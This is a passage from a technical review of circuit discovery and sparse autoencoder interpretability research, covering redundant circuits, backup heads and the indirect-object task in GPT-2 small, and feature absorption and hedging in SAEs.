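| Greedy search (ACDC) | One branch | Both | Both | One branch |
| Gradient scores (EAP) | Neither | Both | Both | Neither |
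| Learned masks (Edge Pruning) | One branch | Both | Both | One branch |

Even a perfect search for the smallest circuit would leave out part of the mechanism, whether it optimized for faithfulness or completeness. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate. A network with ten two-input OR gates would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness has every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, since removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate.

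Backup heads in real models can compensate only partly for a missing head. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of them as OR gates, but cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose a main head contributes 1, and a backup contributes 0.7 but only when the main head is missing. A greedy search over whole heads with a threshold of 0.2 keeps the main head and drops the backup, whichever it tries removing first. With a threshold of 0.4, a search that starts with the main head removes it, because the loss is only 0.3. The search then keeps the backup and reports a circuit built around a head that normally contributes nothing.

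### Recovering both branches in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues combined the two tests to recover the missing branches. Noising alone favours circuits for which the model keeps its original output when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. Their combined objective adds the condition that, on the corrupted prompt, the model should keep its corrupted output when every edge outside the circuit carries its clean value. An OR branch left out of the circuit violates this condition, because its clean value alone restores the right answer.

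They tested this in GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on three tasks: the indirect-object task, the task with years, and an agreement task in which "Many girls insulted" should be followed by "themselves". They used six budgets between 100 and 5,000 edges. In the completeness test, removing the combined circuits hurt the model's performance noticeably more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. The gap was largest for EAP, as expected from the toy gates.

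They also extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. The table shows how much the combined objective reduced the average disagreement on the indirect-object task.

| Edges in circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The reductions are consistent but modest. When two circuits of equal size differ by one swapped edge, they disagree on two edges, so the largest reduction corresponds to about 255 swapped edges out of 5,000. The figures don't show how much disagreement remained. For Edge Pruning, averaging is another possible cause of the reduction. Training on both conditions together made their gradients interfere, so Chen and colleagues trained two sets of masks and averaged them, which would reduce random variation even in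 a network without OR gates.

Faithfulness barely changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning, as Chen and colleagues' theory predicts, though it improved clearly for EAP. They concede that the small changes make it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and describe their contribution as largely theoretical. The extra OR branches matter to someone who wants to switch a behaviour off, because any branch left in place can keep it going.

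The combined method also classifies edges by gate type. It labels an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. Ablations on the indirect-object task supported these labels. Removing one edge of a supposed OR gate had little effect, and removing one edge of a supposed AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. The supposed OR gates also nearly always joined heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same role, while AND gates joined heads with different roles.

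The number of OR gates is less certain. The method mislabels ADDER edges if the noising and denoising circuits differ in size, so Chen and colleagues matched the sizes. The proportions still depended on the search method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three kinds of edge, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges. These figures therefore do not establish how much of GPT-2 small is redundant.

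### Different circuits for one computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues found similar variation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from an earlier sequence. For example, after A B C D, some other words, and A B C again, the right answer is D. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. For each model, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples from each of these five sets, which gave 75 circuits in total.

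The models seem to copy rare and common words by the same mechanism, even though the circuits found for them had different edges. Edges that appeared only in one frequency band's circuits also helped with words from the other bands, and repeated runs within a band produced different circuits that did the same computation. The researchers attribute these differences to greedy pruning, which has to choose among redundant edges and may choose differently when the input changes slightly. As a check, they ran the same procedure on small transformers trained to use two different rules, and it correctly found two mechanisms.

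The edges shared by most bands' circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Much of the variation was therefore in edges that added little to performance, which is a milder problem than a choice between two complete branches.

The way researchers test a circuit can hide the fact that edges are missing. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the search removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

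### Combined ablations in Geneformer

One alternative to pruning is to test every part and report all the effects. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) did this for one layer of Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. Kendiukhov ablated each of 4,065 SAE latents in turn and found 1,393,850 significant effects on latents in three later layers. An earlier study had traced only 30 latents, chosen because they had clear biological labels. Eight of the 20 latents with the most effects in the full map had no label, so choosing latents by label would have missed them.

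Ablating latents one at a time still misses OR gates, however many latents the study covers. Finding them requires ablating latents together, and 4,065 latents form about 8.3 million pairs. Kendiukhov's combined tests covered 20 pairs from the earlier study and eight triplets. Most of these groups came from a single biological pathway.

For each group, Kendiukhov compared the effect of ablating all the latents together with the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect was 0.74 times the sum for pairs and 0.59 times the sum for triplets from the same pathway. If each latent has an effect of 1 on its own, two together have an effect of about 1.5 and three about 1.8. Across the triplets, 94.1% of the 5,000 measured effects on later latents were smaller than the sum, and only seven were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant, that each latent carries a sufficient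 copy of its pathway's information, and that no gates require several latents at once.

The toy gates point to a different reading, in which low ratios of the combined effect to the sum of the separate effects are compatible with gates that need several latents at once. Ablating either input of an AND gate has an effect of 1, and so does ablating both, which gives a ratio of 0.5. With three inputs, the ratio falls to 0.33. An ADDER gives a ratio of exactly 1. Ablating either input of an OR gate has no effect, but ablating both has an effect of 1, so the combined effect is larger than the sum. The near-absence of such effects is therefore evidence against backups among the latents tested.

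Ablating the third latent in each triplet after the other two had little additional effect, with medians between 0.006 and 0.184. This is further evidence against each latent being sufficient on its own, because the last ablation would then have had the largest effect.

The ratios do not establish AND gates either, because they could result simply from the fact that a latent's activation cannot fall below zero. If each of two ablations alone lowers a later latent from 1 to 0.3, both together can lower it by at most 1, so the ratio is at most 1/1.4, or 0.71. This floor also makes the ratio fall as more latents are ablated, so the drop from 0.74 to 0.59 need not mean that redundancy deepens with larger groups. The ratios do show that the effects overlap, and that adding up single-ablation scores would overstate what a group of latents does. Denoising could distinguish between the explanations.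 If the latents were true backups, restoring any one of them in a corrupted run would be enough to restore the effect.

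## The indirect-object task in GPT-2: from one circuit to many

The indirect-object task is the most widely used test case in circuit research. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a circuit for it in GPT-2 small by hand. By 2026, an automated search had found pairs of circuits for the same task in the same model that shared only about 4% of their edges. Researchers disagree about whether such circuits are different mechanisms or different samples from a single mechanism.

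### The circuit found by hand

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the score (logit) the model gives the right name minus the score it gives the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of prompts. To find the heads that affect this difference directly, they replaced what one head sends to the output with what it sends on a prompt containing three unrelated names. They then looked for the heads that feed those heads, and worked back towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. The table describes the classes for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

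| Class of head | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Pass information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | Signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Induction | Give the same signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition (four heads) | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover (three) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
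| Negative name mover (two) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover (eight) | Help produce the answer when the name movers are missing |

In short, the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. If this account is right, repeating the correct name should make errors more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this with prompts that name both people, add a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and then have John give something away. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. Mentioning John again instead of Mary had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the successful prediction is still evidence for it.

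### Faithful, complete and minimal

The circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference when run alone. Wang and colleagues recognized that this result could not establish that the explanation was complete. They imagined a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. A researcher who found only one would have a faithful explanation that left out half the mechanism.

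Their test of completeness therefore compares the circuit C with the full model M after further damage. For every set K of parts in the circuit, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference. In the imagined model, let C be the first circuit and let K be all of it. Nothing remains of the explanation, but the model still does the task with its second circuit, so the gap is large.

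The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. They found only small gaps between the circuit and the full model. The circuit failed the hardest version of the test, a greedy search for the worst subsets, which found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

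"Interpretability in the Wild" uses a looser version of minimality than the usual one. It counts a head as necessary if removing it changes the circuit's performance after some other set of heads has been removed. Both copies of a duplicated circuit pass this test, because each becomes necessary once the other is missing. The usual rule would exclude one copy, because it requires that nothing can be removed without making the explanation fail. All 26 heads passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

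Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup and negative heads, among others. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger one was off by 0.46. A search for the smallest faithful circuit would therefore have chosen the smaller one, which was also the more faithful of the two. Its gaps became obvious only when Wang and colleagues removed more heads from both it and the model, although the greedy search found gaps of similar size in both circuits.

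### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to affect the output directly, and the team labelled the eight strongest as backups.

These heads already behaved in different ways before the ablation. Four acted much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of each clause. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to cope with missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

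In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how much each later layer then contributed directly to the model's preferred answer. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

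Only part of this compensation came from other attention layers taking over. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when an ablation had already weakened that answer. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, these MLPs accounted for almost all of the compensation. A small ablation effect can therefore mean that another component took over or that later layers suppressed the answer less. Either way, a pruning algorithm that ranks components by the effect of removing them will underestimate what the ablated component does in the intact model.

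### A surcharge on edges already used

Backup heads become important only after an ablation, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that several circuits for one task are present and active even in the intact model. They also argue that circuit research has wrongly assumed a unique or nearly unique mechanism for each ability.

They start from DiscoGP, which learns a mask over edges much as Edge Pruning does. Removed edges carry zero instead of a value from a corrupted prompt, so the circuit has to work without help from the rest of the model. (Chen and colleagues call such a circuit a sheaf.) Each edge e has a trainable number l_e, and σ(l_e) turns it into a value between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The search minimises

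L = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · L_overlap,

where

L_sparsity = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e) over all edges E,

L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e) over the edges R of an earlier circuit.

The fidelity term rewards correct answers, and the completeness term favours circuits whose removal disables the model. The other two terms add a penalty of λ_s/|E| for each new edge and (λ_s + λ_o)/|E| for each edge from the earlier circuit. The method is thus an ordinary sparsity prior with an extra penalty on reuse. If two edges can do the same job, the extra penalty pushes the search towards the one outside the earlier circuit.

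The search produced two circuits for the indirect-object task. Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would give 50%.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

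The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. Two random edge sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the surcharge, two runs from different random starts had an IoU of 18.5%. With the surcharge, pairs of circuits found for eight other tasks had IoUs between 5.1% and 11.0%.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search twenty times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and together contained 7,382 distinct edges, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit. They conclude that the runs do not converge on a common core.

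The same numbers support the opposite conclusion, that the overlap is meaningful. Eleven edges appeared in all twenty circuits, despite the penalty for reusing them. Each circuit kept about 2.9% of the model's edges, so if the runs had chosen edges independently at random, the expected number common to all twenty would be practically zero. Eleven looks small next to 7,382, but that total grows with every run. Run alone, the 11 edges scored over 90%.

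The removal test is also evidence against two independent mechanisms, because circuit B cannot take over from circuit A the way a second OR branch would. The model without A still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, along with about 30,000 others, but it performs no better than chance. Either the 96 edges that A and B share are essential to both circuits, or the other edges interfere with B when they are active.

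Circuits A and B are not sparse in components, containing 67.7% and 73.0% of the model's total. Their component sets have an IoU of 64.2%, compared with about 54% expected for random sets of the same sizes. The circuits differ mainly in which connections between components they keep.

### Three edges

Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest set that still worked. They found three edges that on their own reach 86.7% accuracy. These edges form one path from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

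Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover. It is surprising to find it at the centre of a circuit that picks the right name, because in the intact model it lowers the score of the name it attends to, which is usually the right one.

The wiring may explain why the three-edge circuit works. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, but this circuit supplies only the values, which are the content the head moves. With nothing to distinguish the tokens, the head should attend equally to all of them. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the scores of the names it attends to would lower the score for "John" about twice as much. "Mary" would then have the higher score, even though the head had lowered both. If this is right, the circuit works only because ablation has removed the signals that normally direct the head to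 "Mary", and the intact model does not solve the task this way.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model.

| Core edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They take the second row as evidence that no single edge is indispensable. The third row shows that the edges matter a great deal together. This pattern is odd for a chain, because cutting one link should disable the whole path, and cutting more should then change little. In the full model, these edges must therefore also affect the answer through other paths. An accuracy of 31% is well below chance, so the damaged model tends to pick the wrong name.

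Removing the three edges from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They found good circuits without these edges only after splitting the task by whether the correct name comes first, as in the prompt about Mary and John, or second. Those circuits used less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

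Chen and colleagues infer that the core seems indispensable only when researchers treat the two halves as one task. But each half is easier than the full task. A circuit that always scores the first name higher gets every prompt in the first half right without detecting that a name is repeated, so the result does not establish that the model can do the full task without the core.

### Many subsets, one sum

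Chen and colleagues explain the variety of circuits by hypothesizing that a language model contains several faithful circuits for a given task, with very little overlap between them. They call this the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. Their argument relies on components adding their outputs to the residual stream. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the final scores, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions, and different sets of edges can have the same total.

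Suppose six edges raise the right name's lead by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The pairs {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} each raise it by 7, and no two pairs share an edge. A search for a small circuit that picks the right name could return any of the three pairs.

The general proof counts. Take all circuits with s edges, and suppose no edge changes any score by more than B. Record D scores for each circuit and round every one to the nearest multiple of δ. The circuits then fall into at most

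K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, two of them must be in the same box, so their recorded scores differ by at most δ. A stricter counting condition guarantees that some such pair has a low IoU. Finally, if a circuit's scores all stay within half the margin between the full model's top two answers, the circuit gives the same answer as the model.

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. Linearity makes the sums possible, but in a real network the effect of one edge can depend on others, as in an AND gate. Counting shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and two useless circuits can land in the same box. Faithfulness comes from a separate assumption that the pruned circuits' scores stay close to the full model's, which is much of what a circuit search has to establish.

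The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP layer, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶. If each score can take ten rounded values, 47 scores give 10⁴⁷ boxes, which is more than the number of circuits, so the guarantee no longer holds. Comparing two names gives one score per prompt, so the guarantee fails at 47 prompts. The full output gives about 50,000 scores per prompt, so a single prompt is enough. Matching circuits may still exist, particularly in the finer graph of about 32,500 edges that the experiments used, but counting does not prove that they do. The theorem is best read as a conditional result that if two different sets of edges contribute the same amount and each stays close to the full model, both are faithful.

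### Matching the answer or the whole output

In the example with six edges, the full model's lead is 21. Each pair of edges is enough to put the right name ahead, but only all six together reproduce the lead. So the three pairs are parts of one distributed computation, and they look like alternative mechanisms because the test measures only which name is ahead.

Two-name accuracy is lenient because it ignores how far the correct name leads the other and how every other word scores. Chen and colleagues measured how much the criterion matters by running Edge Pruning with its original loss, which penalises any departure from the full model's output distribution, and with a loss that rewards only task performance.

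| Task and loss | Lowest IoU between two runs | Edges in all runs / in any run | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, task only | 0.064 | 35 / 644 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Indirect object, full output | 0.340 | 226 / 787 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python documentation, task only | 0.109 | 329 / 3,241 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python documentation, full output | 0.344 | 1,570 / 5,512 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

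Chen and colleagues suggest that the full-output loss only makes the circuits look stable, because the search keeps edges that serve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. That may account for some of the difference. But an explanation of how GPT-2 does the task should also cover how strongly it prefers its answer, and more circuits can pass a test that ignores this. Even under the stricter full-output loss, the circuits varied a good deal, and the least similar pair shared only about a third of their edges.

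The replacement value also affects the results. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tried the heads within each layer. When the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, 174 of 608 edges appeared in every run, compared with 302 of 6,951 when they were zeros. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found a sharper disagreement in language models from three families, where using zeros and using values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same groups of neurons. That study tested every subset of each group and found that alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The main indirect-object results in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* use zeros, so some of the variety may come from a condition that never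 occurs in normal use.

### Different edges and different mechanisms

IoU compares lists of edges, but two different lists can describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for copying words that differed in their edges but worked on one another's inputs. They also swapped internal activations between runs on rare and common words and found them interchangeable. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, the circuits again had different edges and transferred broadly. They conclude that a search samples from a set of equivalent circuits, and they suggest running it several times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

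This makes low overlap weaker evidence for many mechanisms. Chen and colleagues show that their circuits distribute edges differently across the layers, especially in the middle of the model, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found that structural differences are unreliable evidence of different mechanisms. The 11 common edges also resemble the cores in the copying task, which recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance. The comparison is limited because copying is a simple task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

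The opposite error is also possible, because circuits for different tasks can share parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent within each task, but ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shared parts were mostly MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent. An ablation test can therefore make a circuit look complete when it only contains parts the model needs for many tasks. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer may be such a part. Wang and colleagues found that it was the only individual MLP layer the model needed for the indirect-object task, although ablating all the later MLP layers together also disabled the model.

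### Removing a circuit and searching again

A more direct way to look for an alternative is to remove the whole first circuit and repeat the search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using a task about living and non-living things. In this task, "The victim was examined by the" should be completed with a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" with a thing. They scored each model by its average logit across more than 400 nouns for people minus its average across a similar number of nouns for things, so the result did not depend on any single pair of words.

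They studied GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. For each model, they took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. These circuits contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models.

Much of the effect depended on a few edges. Ablating the top 20 reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models, while ablating the most damaging alternative set of 20 left it at 0.58 or higher. When Punzo and colleagues removed the whole circuit from GPT-2 and searched again, the best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When they removed only the top 20 edges, the best new circuit reached 0.024. They found no strong backup circuit in the larger models either.

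This is good evidence against a second compact circuit of the kind that EAP-IG would detect. Punzo and colleagues note that it does not exclude a backup spread over many edges, or one that appears only with another objective or dataset. The search could also miss redundant routes that share an edge. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the strongest edges in their circuits, and if several routes begin there, removing it disables them all and a new search finds nothing.

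The result agrees better with *All Circuits Lead to Rome* than the two conclusions suggest. On the indirect-object task, banning three edges also kept the search from finding any circuit with an accuracy above 80%. A penalty discourages reuse but still allows it, so the search can keep the few edges it needs and change the rest. Banning those edges tests whether the model can do the task without them.

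Punzo and colleagues' circuits were also stable across three different samples of prompts, with IoUs between 0.8 and 1.0. This suggests that the results don't depend much on which prompts were sampled, but a method that always prefers the same one of two branches would be just as stable.

### Circuits that change with the wording

Chen and colleagues' split by name order raises the possibility that the model handles what people call one task as several. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. They used a variant of EAP-IG that selects edges more consistently when the prompts are resampled.

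For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in the indirect-object task and the task with years, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

Arbitrary choices between redundant edges would not easily produce this pattern, because they should also make circuits within a group differ. Low overlap still does not prove that the model computes the answer differently, but Wu and colleagues give one example of a functional difference. A circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones when they applied it to another prompt.

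They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. A size budget makes the problem worse when researchers average edge scores over templates, as they usually do. Suppose half the prompts come from each of two templates. An edge that scores 1 on one template and 0 on the other averages 0.5, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.6 on both. With a tight enough budget, the circuit contains only edges that are moderately important to both templates and omits the most important edges for each.

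Even for one prompt, the smallest circuit that passes a test can pass by chance. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − q/Q|, where Q is how much the full model's output changes between the corrupted and clean prompts, and q is the same change for the circuit. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, where 0 is perfect, but adding more edges raised the score to around 80. Wu and colleagues trace most such high scores to prompts on which Q is close to zero, where dividing by Q turns a small error into a huge score. They also score each circuit size by the worst result at that size or any larger one, to avoid rewarding a small circuit that does well by chance.

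## First-letter features: how a sparsity penalty puts exceptions into general features

Circuit searches choose among parts that a network already has, such as heads and edges. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) creates its own parts, so its sparsity prior also affects what each part stands for. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The paper calls this feature absorption, because a specific latent takes over the direction of a general feature and leaves the general latent with exceptions.

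### Why the exception is cheaper

Suppose a parent feature ("starts with S") is present on 25% of inputs. Its child ("short") is present on 5% of inputs, and only when the parent is. Their directions are orthogonal and have length 1. An SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can use the child's latent to represent both directions and the parent's latent only when the parent is present without the child.

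| Input | Share of inputs | Total activation, separate latents | Total activation, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Expected L1 | | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Expected L0 | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The 1.41 is the length of the two directions added together. Both versions reconstruct every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower with absorption however small λ is. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the reconstruction term of an SAE's loss is directly tied to the model's behaviour.

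A small change to the encoder is enough to create the exception. The parent's latent normally measures how much of the parent's direction an input contains. If it also subtracts the amount of the child's direction, its activation is 1 − 0 = 1 when the parent is alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are present. Its decoder direction stays the same, so a researcher who looks only at the decoder sees a "starts with S" latent with no sign of the exception.

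Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty falls steadily as the child's latent absorbs more of the parent's direction. Their proof allows decoder directions longer than 1, so the final penalty is 0.25 rather than 0.27.

They also trained a small SAE on four orthogonal features with these frequencies. The SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When the child occurred only with the parent, it absorbed the parent's direction into the child's latent but still recovered the other two features.

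Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another run, the parent was absent from 5% of the child's appearances. Full absorption would have wrongly added the parent direction in those cases, so the SAE absorbed the parent only partially. The parent's latent had an activation of 1.00 when the parent was alone and 0.67 when the child was also present. Varying the parent's strength also led to partial absorption, because the SAE needed the parent's latent to correct for the variation. That latent had an activation of only 0.22 when both features were at full strength.

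A size budget can cause absorption without any L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues showed this on toy data with 12 features, using a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents per input, k, across a batch. They set k to 2, and inputs contained 2.14 features on average. Absorbing the parent into the child's latent reduced the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which fit the budget. Setting k to 2.14 would have removed this incentive in the toy data, whereas an L1 penalty favors absorption at any setting.

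### "Short" in Gemma-2-2B

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on it. Chanin and colleagues gave the model a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the word being asked about ("dog" in this example). A linear probe is a linear classifier trained with labels, and it can use every dimension of the activations. For each probe, they then found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction.

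None of the SAEs matched the probes. When a first-letter latent was active in an SAE with a low L0, the word usually began with that letter, but the latent was inactive on many other words that did too. First-letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 were active on more of the correct words, but also on words with other first letters.

In one layer-3 SAE, the main "starts with S" latent had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no false positives or false negatives. It was inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the probe's "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

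Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model also uses the general direction for "short", and that the exception comes from the SAE.

A general feature can also be divided without causing a problem. Another SAE had one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and one for those starting with a lowercase l. Researchers call this feature splitting, and they can recover the general feature by using both latents together. Absorption is harder to correct because researchers can't tell from the "starts with S" latent which words it leaves out.

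### Measuring absorption

To count absorption without counting ordinary splitting, Chanin and colleagues used four steps for each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. Start with the best one and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Find the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those tokens. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
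4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens with that first letter that the probe classifies correctly.

The thresholds came from inspecting the data, but the researchers expect similar results over a fairly wide range. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakened. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has already moved information about the first letter to the position where the model answers, so ablations at the original word have little effect.

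*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces the ablation with a direct calculation. It classifies a case as full absorption when the main latents are inactive and another latent accounts for at least 40% of the activation along the probe's direction. It also extends the test from letters to families of concepts, which matters because spelling is an unusual task for a language model.

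Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but changing either setting did not solve the problem. A higher L0 reduced absorption but made the latents less precise, and a smaller dictionary causes a different distortion.

### Too few latents

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe how an SAE with fewer latents than features mixes correlated features into the same latent. If the same parent and child have only one latent between them, and it points exactly along the parent's direction, it misses the child on 5% of inputs, for an expected squared error of 0.050. Adding 0.24 of the child's direction for each unit of the parent's lowers the error to 0.038. The SAE they trained on these frequencies mixed in about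 a quarter.

Feature hedging comes from the reconstruction term. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent it when a child feature never appears without its parent, because a latent that blends the two is active no more often than one that represents only the parent. When two features tend not to occur together, the SAE subtracts some of one from the other's latent.

Hedging in Gemma-2-2B was measured by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs, continuing training, and checking how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. It was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer but still present at 65,536. No one knows how many features a language model has, and even SAEs this wide seem to miss some, so hedging probably affects most SAEs in use.

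### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* showed on synthetic data that even an SAE with enough latents blends features when its budget of active latents is too small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain why with an example of two equally strong features and a budget of one active latent. The first feature appears alone on 40% of inputs, and both appear together on another 40%. A latent that represents only the first feature has an expected error of 0.40, because it misses the second feature whenever both are present. A latent that mixes the two in a ratio of 6 to 4 has an expected error of 0.15.

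They also prove that if any input has more active features than the budget allows, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training will move an SAE away from it. They confirmed this by starting an SAE at the correct solution for five features and training it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the true 2.0. Each latent gained a positive component of the features that tended to occur with its own, and a negative component of those that tended not to. For example, if French poetry and Harry Potter rarely occur together, the latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

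Too high an L0 produces blends for a different reason. The SAE has active latents to spare, so it can reconstruct an input from several mixed directions whose unwanted parts cancel, and the limit on active latents no longer discourages this. But training doesn't favor the blends either, so the damage is easier to undo. In the same synthetic data, where the true L0 was 11, an SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

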